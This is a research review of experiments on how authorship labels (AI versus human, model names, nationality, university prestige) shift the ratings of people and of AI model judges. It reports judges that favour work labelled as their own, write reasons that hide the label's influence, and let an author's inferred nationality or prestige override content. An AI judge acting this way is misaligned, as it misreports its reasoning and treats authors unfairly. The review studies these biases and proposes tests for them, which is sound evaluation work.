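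A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that a text has less influence on the reader. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named AI as the author. These ratings measure people's opinion of the arguments. To find out whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, researchers have to measure people's views before and after reading.

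*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey experiment that Stanford HAI's policy brief describes. The 1,601 participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message in favour of it, and rated their support again. The message came with a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed that a person had.

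Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. These results rule out the AI label cancelling most of a message's effect, but it could still reduce the effect by up to about 30% relative to the human label. The estimated loss was 1.82 points among participants who believed the labels, just short of statistical significance, and 3.13 points among older participants, which was statistically significant. The paper's title is somewhat more definite than these results justify.

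The experiment shows that people can know AI wrote a text and still be persuaded by it about as much as they would without the label. It does not show people rating a text as less accurate and being persuaded anyway, because the AI label also did not significantly lower ratings of the message's accuracy.

The experiment also cannot show whether a label helps people resist false claims, because Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in the messages. Being persuaded by an accurate message is not a mistake. A better test would add a version with an invented statistic and measure whether the AI label reduces persuasion more for that version than for the accurate one.

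Few experiments vary both correctness and the authorship label, and those discussed here mostly concern headlines, social media posts and short health answers. None asked raters to choose between a right and a wrong chatbot answer to the same question, which is the judgement that preference data record. This would be fairly simple to test with questions that have known answers, such as arithmetic or programming problems. Some raters would see each pair of answers without labels, and others would see it with the same AI label on both answers. The label would have helped if a larger share of the raters who saw it chose the right answer.

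## Model judges told that a person or an AI wrote the answer

Authorship labels can affect model judges' choices as well as people's. A model judge receives its instructions and the answers in a single block of text, called a prompt, and a label adds a few words to it. Researchers usually put the label directly before each answer, but one can also get in unintentionally, for example through a file name or a sentence about how the writer used AI.

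Some AI systems search for documents before answering a question and then cite them, and these documents can also carry authorship labels. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding authorship information changed three models' citation quality by 3% to 18%, and that the models favored documents labeled as human-written.

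### The label-swap test

In a label-swap test, researchers give a judge the same pair of texts without labels, with true labels and with the labels swapped, and count how often each text wins. Each pair should appear in both orders, or in random order, because some model judges favour whichever answer comes first. For example, a judge might pick the human text in 50 of 100 comparisons without labels, 65 with true labels and 40 with swapped labels (invented numbers). The human text then wins 25 fewer comparisons with swapped labels than with true ones, although neither text has changed. The test can't show whether the judge penalises the AI label or rewards the human one, because every labelled pair contains both.

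Model judges are easier to test than people in one respect, because researchers can start a new conversation for each condition and have the same judge compare the same texts under every label with no record of its earlier choices. But a judge may respond differently to identical prompts, so researchers need to repeat each condition to measure this variation. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), AI models reviewed the same version of a paper twice, and the two ratings differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions.

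### Thirteen models judge literary style

In *The human-authorship halo*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin gave 13 model judges the same task as their human participants. The human texts were 30 of the 99 retellings in Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, in Barbara Wright's English translation. GPT-4 wrote its versions from Queneau's plain opening account and a short instruction, such as one to rewrite the story as science fiction. The judges, tested between April and June 2025, included GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Each made every comparison three times.

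| | Human text chosen, no labels | Human text chosen, true labels | Human text chosen, swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% | 34.3 points |

Every model shifted more than people did on average. Llama 4 Maverick shifted least and GPT-3.5 Turbo most. The effect was about as large with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's name on the human label does not explain the models' preference.

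Models may not generally be more sensitive to labels than people are. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, swapping the labels changed people's choices by 32 to 37 points, about as much as it changed the models' choices here. People can also skim past a label, whereas a model processes every word of its prompt.

In a second study, the same 13 models and GPT-4 each wrote a version in all 30 styles, and all 14 then compared every model's versions with Queneau's. Across 17,596 judgements, they chose the human text 60.1% of the time with true labels and 34.3% with swapped ones, a difference of about 26 points. The preference for the human label therefore does not depend on GPT-4's particular writing.

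### How the judges' reasons changed

One of the styles was a lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". Wright's version follows this rule, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it had the human label, compared with 11 of 38 when it had the AI label. They also gave a short reason for each choice, and in one of these GPT-4o Mini praised GPT-4's version for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose that version less often with the human label (6 of 33) than with the AI label (12 of 31), though this difference could be due to chance.

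For Cockney speech, which has no such rule to check, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs when the labels were true and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling for its commitment to the accent when it was labeled as human-written, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written.

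To see how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin compared the explanations in 5,846 cases from the second study in which a model had judged the same two texts twice, once with true labels and once with swapped labels. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of cases. Since the overall shift was about 26 points, roughly 29% of cases must have changed in favour of the human label and about 3% against it. Three language models coded the arguments in the explanations. When a model's explanations under both sets of labels discussed whether a text followed the rules of its style, the argument switched to favouring the other text 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

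The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons show how a judge justifies its choice but not what caused it, and they may not mention the label. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) found that model judges relied on irrelevant cues in the prompt without acknowledging them. A judge's explanations are therefore a poor way to find out whether labels affect it.

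### Tests on newer models

The 2026 experiments had more mixed results. In *Label Over Logic?*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 505 people rated the logic of news comments on a 5-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. People, however, rated the fallacious comments at 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Their ratings of the sound comments hardly changed. The human label seems to have made people more willing to accept bad arguments, but the AI label made them no more critical than having no label.

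Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that both people and model judges trusted the same content more when it was labeled as human-written. Whether to trust content is a less precise question than whether an argument contains a fallacy, so the label may influence the answer more.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) put the label in a file name included in the prompt. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. They scored each document 152 times under each of six names, including "Document.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_ChatGPT.md".

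Popov reports that Sonnet scored files with AI labels higher than files with human ones, but the human side of this comparison combines the file from "Sergey" with the file that named nobody. The paper's other figures imply that Sonnet gave the AI-labelled files and the Sergey file almost exactly the same average score, both about 0.25 points above the unlabelled file. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the AI-labelled files about 0.15 points below the Sergey file, and Argon scored them about 0.25 below. When Popov repeated the test with 90 texts by AI models, all three judges scored texts with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with human names.

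These averages can hide opposite effects on different documents. Sonnet's average difference of zero between the AI labels and "Sergey" combines a penalty of about 0.2 points for an article on Welsh chess with a bonus of about 0.25 for a sample exam answer. Testing only one of these documents would have led to the wrong conclusion about Sonnet's general behaviour.

A penalty of 0.15 points out of 10 is small, but GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for the same document and label also varied little, with 95% of them within about 0.3 points of the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a document labelled as Sergey's would outscore an identical one with an AI label about three times in four. The small score differences that Popov found therefore don't show that the effect has disappeared, and they could produce large shifts when a judge has to choose between similar texts, as in the literary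 experiment.

Leysen and colleagues tested a label that AI reviewers already encounter. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, requires authors to describe how they used AI. The researchers took 150 papers submitted for 2027 and replaced only this description. In October and November 2026, six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10.

No reviewer's ratings differed significantly between papers said to have been written with AI help and papers whose authors were said to have used no AI. Saying that AI had helped with code or research also made no significant difference for the four reviewers that rated those versions. Another statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step. This statement lowered Argon's ratings by 0.48 points and Sonnet 5.5's by 0.19 when they were asked for a rating without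 a written review. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, also gave significantly lower ratings, but the other three reviewers did not.

All six reviewers lowered their ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points depending on the reviewer and the instructions. That was also the only statement about AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the content, so a lack of accountability could explain part of the drop. The overall pattern resembles Altay and Gilardi's finding that people marked down headlines labelled as AI-generated but not those for articles that AI had only polished.

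| Experiment | Models | When tested | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The human-authorship halo*, first study | 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick | April–June 2025 | Swapping labels moved choices by 34 points |
| *Label Over Logic?* | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | No significant difference between labels |
| Popov, human-written documents | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | About −0.15, 0 and −0.25 out of 10, compared with "Sergey" |
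| Popov, AI-written documents | The same three | Autumn 2026 | −0.11, −0.12 and −0.13 out of 10, compared with human names |
| Leysen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon, Jev | October–November 2026 | No significant change for AI assistance, −0.22 to −4.12 out of 10 for an AI author |

### Stated trust in algorithms and actual bets

A model's stated trust in algorithms may not match how it treats their work. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared the trust ratings a model gives when asked directly (stated trust) with which predictor it chooses (revealed trust).

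In mid-2024, researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100. The questions covered 27 tasks, such as forecasting the weather and recommending a gift. All eight models gave the human experts higher trust ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points.

For six of the tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The models had to bet an imaginary $100 on which would get the next prediction right. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always followed the records would have backed each equally often. But the models as a group backed the algorithm more often in every task, and as much as 70% of the time when the task was predicting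 students' performance.

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with larger and smaller versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. Their regression results imply the following chances that a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
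| Smaller models, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The smaller models from 2024 usually backed the algorithm even when the expert had the better record. The newer models mostly backed whichever had the better record, and their remaining tendency to favour the algorithm narrowly missed statistical significance. The average gap in their stated trust between experts and algorithms was now close to zero, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain.

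The 2024 results are the opposite of those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing its results. They also show why a developer should test a judge's choices as well as its stated attitudes. But a preference between forecasters may not carry over to written answers, and results for the word "algorithm" may not apply to "AI", since the models in 2024 expressed less trust in an "LLM agent" than in an "algorithm".

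### Where the effect might come from

Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned the preference for human labels from their training text. If people often write critically about AI-generated work, the words "AI-generated" will make a critical continuation more likely. They also suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people, and that this deference extends to work labeled as human. Another possibility is that the judge treats the label as evidence of quality because some kinds of AI work tend to be worse.

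Running the label-swap test at different stages of training would help separate the first two explanations. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on preference data. If the model already favoured human labels after the first stage, that preference would have come from the text. If the preference appeared only after the second stage, preference training would be the more likely cause. Haverals and Martin tested finished models, so their results fit either explanation. Preference data often consist of choices between two AI answers, which would give a model little opportunity to learn a penalty for AI labels directly.

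If models learn the preference from text, it should also change as people write differently about AI. Bo and colleagues suggest that more favourable views of AI in the training data and improvements in the models' reasoning may both have contributed to the change in stated trust between 2024 and 2026. Training the same model separately on older and newer text would test the effect of the training data more directly than comparing models that differ in many other ways.

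If a judge treats the label as evidence, the label should matter less when the judge has better evidence. Some results fit this. The models in *Label Over Logic?* could find the fallacies by reading the comments, and labels made little difference to their ratings. The newer models in the betting experiment relied mainly on the predictors' records. AI reviewers ignored disclosed AI help with writing, which they could judge from the text, but some penalised papers whose experiments were said to be run by an AI agent, which are harder to check from a paper.

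The lipogram result is harder to explain as judges using the label as evidence. A judge can count the forbidden letters whoever wrote the text, so the label should not have mattered. But models can be bad at counting letters, so the label may still have served as evidence. The explanation also gives no obvious reason why, in Popov's results, an AI label lowered Sonnet's score for a chess article and raised it for an exam answer.

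A judge that uses the label as evidence may still give it too much weight. Leysen and colleagues argue that doubts about AI-run experiments should lead a reviewer to examine the code and data, not to lower the rating because of the disclosure alone. A reviewer that cannot run the code, like a reader who cannot check advice, could reasonably lower its rating, but only by as much as any extra errors in AI-run experiments justify.

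### Whether reasoning or instructions help

Writing a review before giving a rating reduced the label's effect for some AI reviewers but not all. Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered its ratings for a supposed AI author by 4.12 points when it gave only a rating, and by 0.51 when it wrote a review first. Argon's penalty for the AI agent fell from 0.48 to 0.32, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's penalty for an AI author was 0.42 without a review and 0.47 with one. All the language models ran at low reasoning effort, so the experiment did not test the effect of extended reasoning. In the literary experiment, even DeepSeek R1, which is designed to reason at length before answering, responded to the labels more strongly than people did on average.

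The way a judge reasons may matter more than how much it reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The labels attributed summaries either to a language model or to older software that extracts sentences, so the experiment did not compare AI with human authorship. The judges gave verdicts with the labels swapped and then saw the true labels. Judges that had given a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Asking them to first consider criteria such as accuracy and completeness made little difference, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

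The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write notes supported by quotations and then score the summaries using only those notes. This is promising, but Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of their other results are puzzling. When judges gave a direct verdict, true labels moved their choices in the direction of the label, but swapped labels hardly did. A consistent preference for one label would not produce this pattern.

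Telling the judge to ignore the label would be easier, but Haverals and Martin, Popov, and Leysen and colleagues did not try this. The instruction could increase the label's effect by drawing attention to it, though *Label Over Logic?* gives some reason to doubt that, because its prompts deliberately pointed out the labels and the models' ratings still barely changed. A developer could check by running the label-swap test on the same judge with and without the instruction.

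## Model judges told which model, person or institution wrote the answer

An authorship label can be as broad as "written by AI", or it can name a particular model (sometimes the judge itself) or the author's country or university. These names can affect the rating through whatever the judge's training text contained about them.

### Names of models

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name, Gemini's carried Claude's,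 and Claude's carried ChatGPT's. The other set rotated the names in the opposite direction.

The table shows how often a judge picked its own post as the best, depending on the name attached to it:

| Judge | No label | Judge's own name | Another model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |

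The own-name column has the highest figure only in Claude's row, so the judges did not consistently favour their own names. Gemini's name lowered the share for all three judges, including Gemini. With true labels, all three judges gave Claude's posts 54% to 60% of their votes. The names therefore seem to affect votes mainly through reputations that the judges share.

The paper's figures contradict its statement in one passage that judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. With the first set of false labels, Claude gave 54% of its votes to posts labelled "ChatGPT" and Gemini gave 51% of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", so neither gave most of its votes to posts labelled with its own name.

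These shares exaggerate the effect of any single name, because the labels on the two competing posts changed together. The experiment also used only ten titles. Ratings of individual posts moved by at most 12 points out of 100. The change was mainly in ratings for informativeness, and ratings for conciseness hardly moved. As with human raters, a modest change in how good a text seems to a model judge can decide which of two similar texts it picks.

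A model's reputation can also be out of date. A judge's training text ends months before its release, and a name such as "Gemini" covers many versions that differ greatly in ability.

When a judge sees its own name on an answer, it is hard to tell whether the model's reputation or self-favour affects the rating. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by not naming any model. They told ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that an item was "your own selection" or came from "another language model".

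Each model had chosen 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 single sentences describing characters, events, settings and styles. The selections contained no writing by any of the models, so style could not reveal their origin. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed every selection twice, labelled once as the judge's own and once as another model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The selection's true origin had no detectable effect.

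Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those attributed to another model. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own by 0.28 points and left the others almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections attributed to another model by 0.34 points and left those labelled as its own unchanged.

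Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A simple tendency to approve of one's own work would have raised feasibility scores too. Perhaps proposals that seem more original also seem harder to carry out.

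Popov's file names, which included "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "Gemini", produced no such consistent pattern. On the four human-written documents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored files with their own family's name lower than files with a rival's name (by 0.04 and 0.10 points out of 10), while Gemini 4 Argon scored files with its family's name 0.05 points higher. When the judges scored texts that their own family had written, the correct name added 0.16 points for Argon and 0.02 for the other two, compared with a rival's name. Chae and colleagues may have found a more consistent pattern because "your own selection" is explicit, whereas "Document_from_Claude.md" identifies the judge's own work only if the judge identifies itself as Claude.

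The averages again hide large differences between documents. Sonnet scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under a rival's, but scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher. How the judge receives the document may also matter. In the main experiment, Popov included the exam answer and its file name in the prompt, and Claude's name raised Sonnet's average score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up with uploaded files, the name lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49. The follow-up covered only one document and one judge, and the software also differed. Still, it suggests developers should run a label-swap test in the same system they use for real evaluations.

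### Authorship implied by the conversation

A conversation can imply that the judge wrote an answer even without a label. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. If the user asks for a rating of an answer in an earlier model turn, the format implies that the judge wrote it, whether or not it did. The format gives no such sign when a developer pastes the answer into the user's turn along with the request for a rating.

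Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to judge work more leniently when the conversation implies that they wrote it, but that telling them so explicitly makes little difference. Chae and colleagues did find an effect of stated authorship, but their judges were rating originality and similar qualities, which have no answer key. Giving the judge the answer in a new conversation removes the implication that the judge wrote it.

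Seeing its own earlier answer also makes a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's small model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then let it answer again, in most cases after showing it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

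In a much easier task, identifying which of two numbers was even, the model usually changed a wrong answer, so it was not simply copying what it saw. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown. So seeing an earlier answer mostly makes the model keep a choice it would find plausible anyway, which could still include many errors on hard questions.

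### The author's nationality

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how the stated source of a text affects a model's agreement with it. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, renewable energy and the war in Ukraine. The same four models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. They rated each statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine sources, including "a person", "a person from China", "a person from France" and each of the four models.

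Without a stated source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer, and usually around 95%, so a label could lower agreement much more than raise it. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from a Chinese company, with an average drop of 6.2 percentage points compared with no source. Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model changed each judge's average by less than one point.

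The drop was much larger for the three topics in international politics (Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza). On these topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok's by 14, Mistral's by 4.5 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant, but o3-mini's was.

Such averages can include ratings that fell to zero. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% rating was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal, publicly funded health care fell from 95% to 0% when the author was changed to "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system.

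Germani and Spitale argue that the models mark a statement down when it conflicts with the view they have associated with the stated nationality, rather than out of hostility to that nationality. The variation across topics supports this, since a general bias against Chinese authors would not produce it. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral gave slightly higher agreement ratings to statements attributed to a Chinese person than to unattributed ones, and slightly lower ratings to those attributed to an American. On environmental topics, the Chinese label had no visible effect.

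The judges were asked whether they agreed with a statement, but if this explanation is right, they seem to have assessed whether its supposed author would make it. The author's nationality is poor evidence against the statement. People who argue against their own government's position often risk something by doing so, which is, if anything, a reason to take them more seriously.

The experiment measured agreement, not quality, and a judge can disagree with an essay but still rate it as well written. A name that suggests a nationality had much less effect on Popov's scores for writing. Compared with "Sergey", the name "Chen" made no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol's average score and lowered the other two judges' averages by 0.05 points out of 10. However, Argon's small average change combined a 0.24-point increase for the exam answer with a 0.35-point decrease for the book excerpt.

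In Germani and Spitale's experiment, the labels that named a model also named its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", which makes the results on self-favour hard to interpret. Three of the four judges agreed with a statement less when told they had written it than when they saw no source. DeepSeek's agreement with statements supporting Taiwanese independence, for example, fell from 50% to 0% when the label named DeepSeek as the author. It cited the One-China policy, so the country may have mattered more than the claim that the statement was its own.

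### Famous economists and universities

According to Popov, leading economics journals began using an AI service called Refine in 2026 to check the technical quality of papers before publication. If such a tool receives the title page along with the paper, the authors' names and universities could affect its assessment.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, tested how an author's name or university affects models' ratings of 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals. They made 27 versions of each paper: one with no author information, ten with the names of different prominent economists, ten with different randomly generated names and six with different universities. Four models, acting as reviewers for a top economics journal, rated all 8,910 versions from 1 ("definite reject") to 6 ("accept as is").

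The table shows how much each name or university changed the rating compared with the anonymous version:

| Author information | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
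| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang Technological University | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Changes smaller than 0.07 points could all be due to chance, as could Claude's 0.08-point change for Harvard. Three of the four models clearly favoured famous economists. For GPT-4o mini, a famous man's name raised the rating by more than 0.30 points, the difference between papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. This increase was much smaller than the 1.19-point difference between papers from the top journals and papers from unranked ones.

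A model judge that is unaffected by one sign of prestige may still be affected by another. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no preference for famous economists, but it rated papers higher when they were attributed to MIT and lower when they were attributed to Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. A test that varied only author names would have missed this bias.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also report that the three models that favoured famous names rated work attributed to prominent women 0.05 to 0.10 points lower than work attributed to prominent men. The comparison involves only five women and five men. The men may be better known, which could explain the gap at least as well as gender, since none of the three models rated random female names below random male ones.

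Model judges may respond to an author's university because they infer an impressive career from it. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, found that language models assumed authors at prestigious institutions had published far more than authors at less prestigious ones. A reviewer that assumes this is crediting the author with achievements it has not been shown.

The four judges in the economics experiment were fairly small models from 2024 and early 2025, so current AI reviewers may behave differently. But *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several newer studies in which AI reviewers favoured elite universities, prominent authors, seniority or long publication records.

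### When a name is evidence

A model judge that can't check a claim, such as a recommended dose, can reasonably treat the claim's source as evidence, just as a human reader can.

Probability theory says how far a source should move the judge. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the judge's confidence in its own answer is *p*. A source that is right with probability *a* then gives the other answer. If the source's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the judge's confidence should become:

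p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

A judge that is 80% confident in its answer and disagrees with a source that is 70% accurate should end up 63% confident, so it should keep its answer. It should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own initial confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with this standard by stating the other model's accuracy in the prompt. When its first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, Gemma gave up answers that it should have kept:

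| Stated accuracy of the source | Should switch if its confidence is below | Switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

A source that is right 50% of the time on such questions is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma often changed its answer when such a source disagreed. Across all levels of accuracy, contradictory advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as the formula implies, while supportive advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Gemma switched more often when the source was more accurate, but it still gave the source too much weight, even though the prompt stated the source's exact accuracy. A name such as "MIT" comes with no accuracy figure, so the judge has to estimate one.

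It is less obvious that a name should matter when the judge can read the whole text and only has to assess its quality. One argument in favour is that a judge's impression of a long paper is imprecise, and the author's usual standard can help to correct it. Statisticians would estimate the paper's quality as:

w × impression + (1 − w) × author's average

The weight *w* is the variance in quality among the author's papers, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judge's errors. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, *w* is 0.8. A paper that seems worth 5 out of 10, from an author whose papers average 7, then gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. By this reasoning, a small bonus for a famous economist could make ratings more accurate.

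However, a developer can make a model judge more precise by running it several times and averaging the results. This reduces its random errors and brings *w* closer to 1, so the author's name contributes less. Averaging does not remove mistakes that the judge makes every time, but the author's reputation might not correct those either.

Telling the judge which model wrote each answer also defeats the purpose of comparing models. If the judge adds points for Claude's reputation, the higher score may improve that reputation even though nobody has learned anything new about Claude's answers.

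Judges that favor academic prestige can also affect people's careers. *Need or Reputation?* notes that recognition and early funding tend to bring more of both, and that scholars can be shut out of prestigious journals for reasons other than the quality of their work. If a judge treats prestige as a sign of credibility, it adds to those scholars' disadvantage by rating their next paper lower from the start. Even if favoring prestige made ratings slightly more accurate on average, the errors it caused would mostly affect good work by unknown authors.

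Researchers need to vary the quality of the text as well as the name to find out whether a judge uses the name in addition to reading the text or instead of reading it. A judge that treats the name as limited evidence will still mark down a clearly bad answer from a respected source. The economics reviewers partly passed this test, since they rated papers from better journals higher and the names only shifted those ratings.

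*Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a case in which a label outweighed the content. Four AI models scored strategies for defending computer networks. The researchers named a poor strategy "optimal defender" and the optimal one "defender", and the poor strategy often scored at least as high as the optimal one. The name "optimal defender" implied competence without identifying an author, but a respected author's name can also imply competence.

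Developers who want to use a source's reliability could keep it separate from the rating of the text. The judge would first score the answer without being told its source. For factual claims the judge could not check, the developer would then apply the source's measured accuracy on similar questions. The questions would have to be similar because a model's accuracy on drug doses is weak evidence of the quality of its advice to a grieving friend.

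## Authorship guessed from style when no label is shown

When no authorship label is shown, raters may still guess from an answer's style whether a person or an AI wrote it. For the guess to change a rating, the rater has to notice a cue, such as a stock phrase, take it as a sign of AI or human authorship, and mark the answer up or down for that reason. A rater may miss the cue, misread it, or guess correctly and not care. A rater may also dislike the phrase no matter who wrote it, and lower the rating without guessing who the author is.

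### How well people recognise AI text

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read self-descriptions from professional, dating and holiday-rental profiles, some written by users and some by language models from before ChatGPT, and guessed which ones AI had written. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Paying them for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback made little difference.

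The guesses were not random, because participants agreed with each other more often than chance would explain. They relied on the same cues, and many of the cues were misleading:

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to suggest | What it actually suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | Human |
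| First-person speech or family topics | Human | Neither |

Readers could have done better by using only the valid cues. Jakesch and colleagues asked other people to mark nonsensical or repetitive profiles, without asking who wrote them. A rule that attributed a profile to AI if at least a third of these people marked it was right 58.8% of the time. The misleading cues also made readers easy to fool. When the researchers selected AI profiles with features that readers associate with people, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people wrote.

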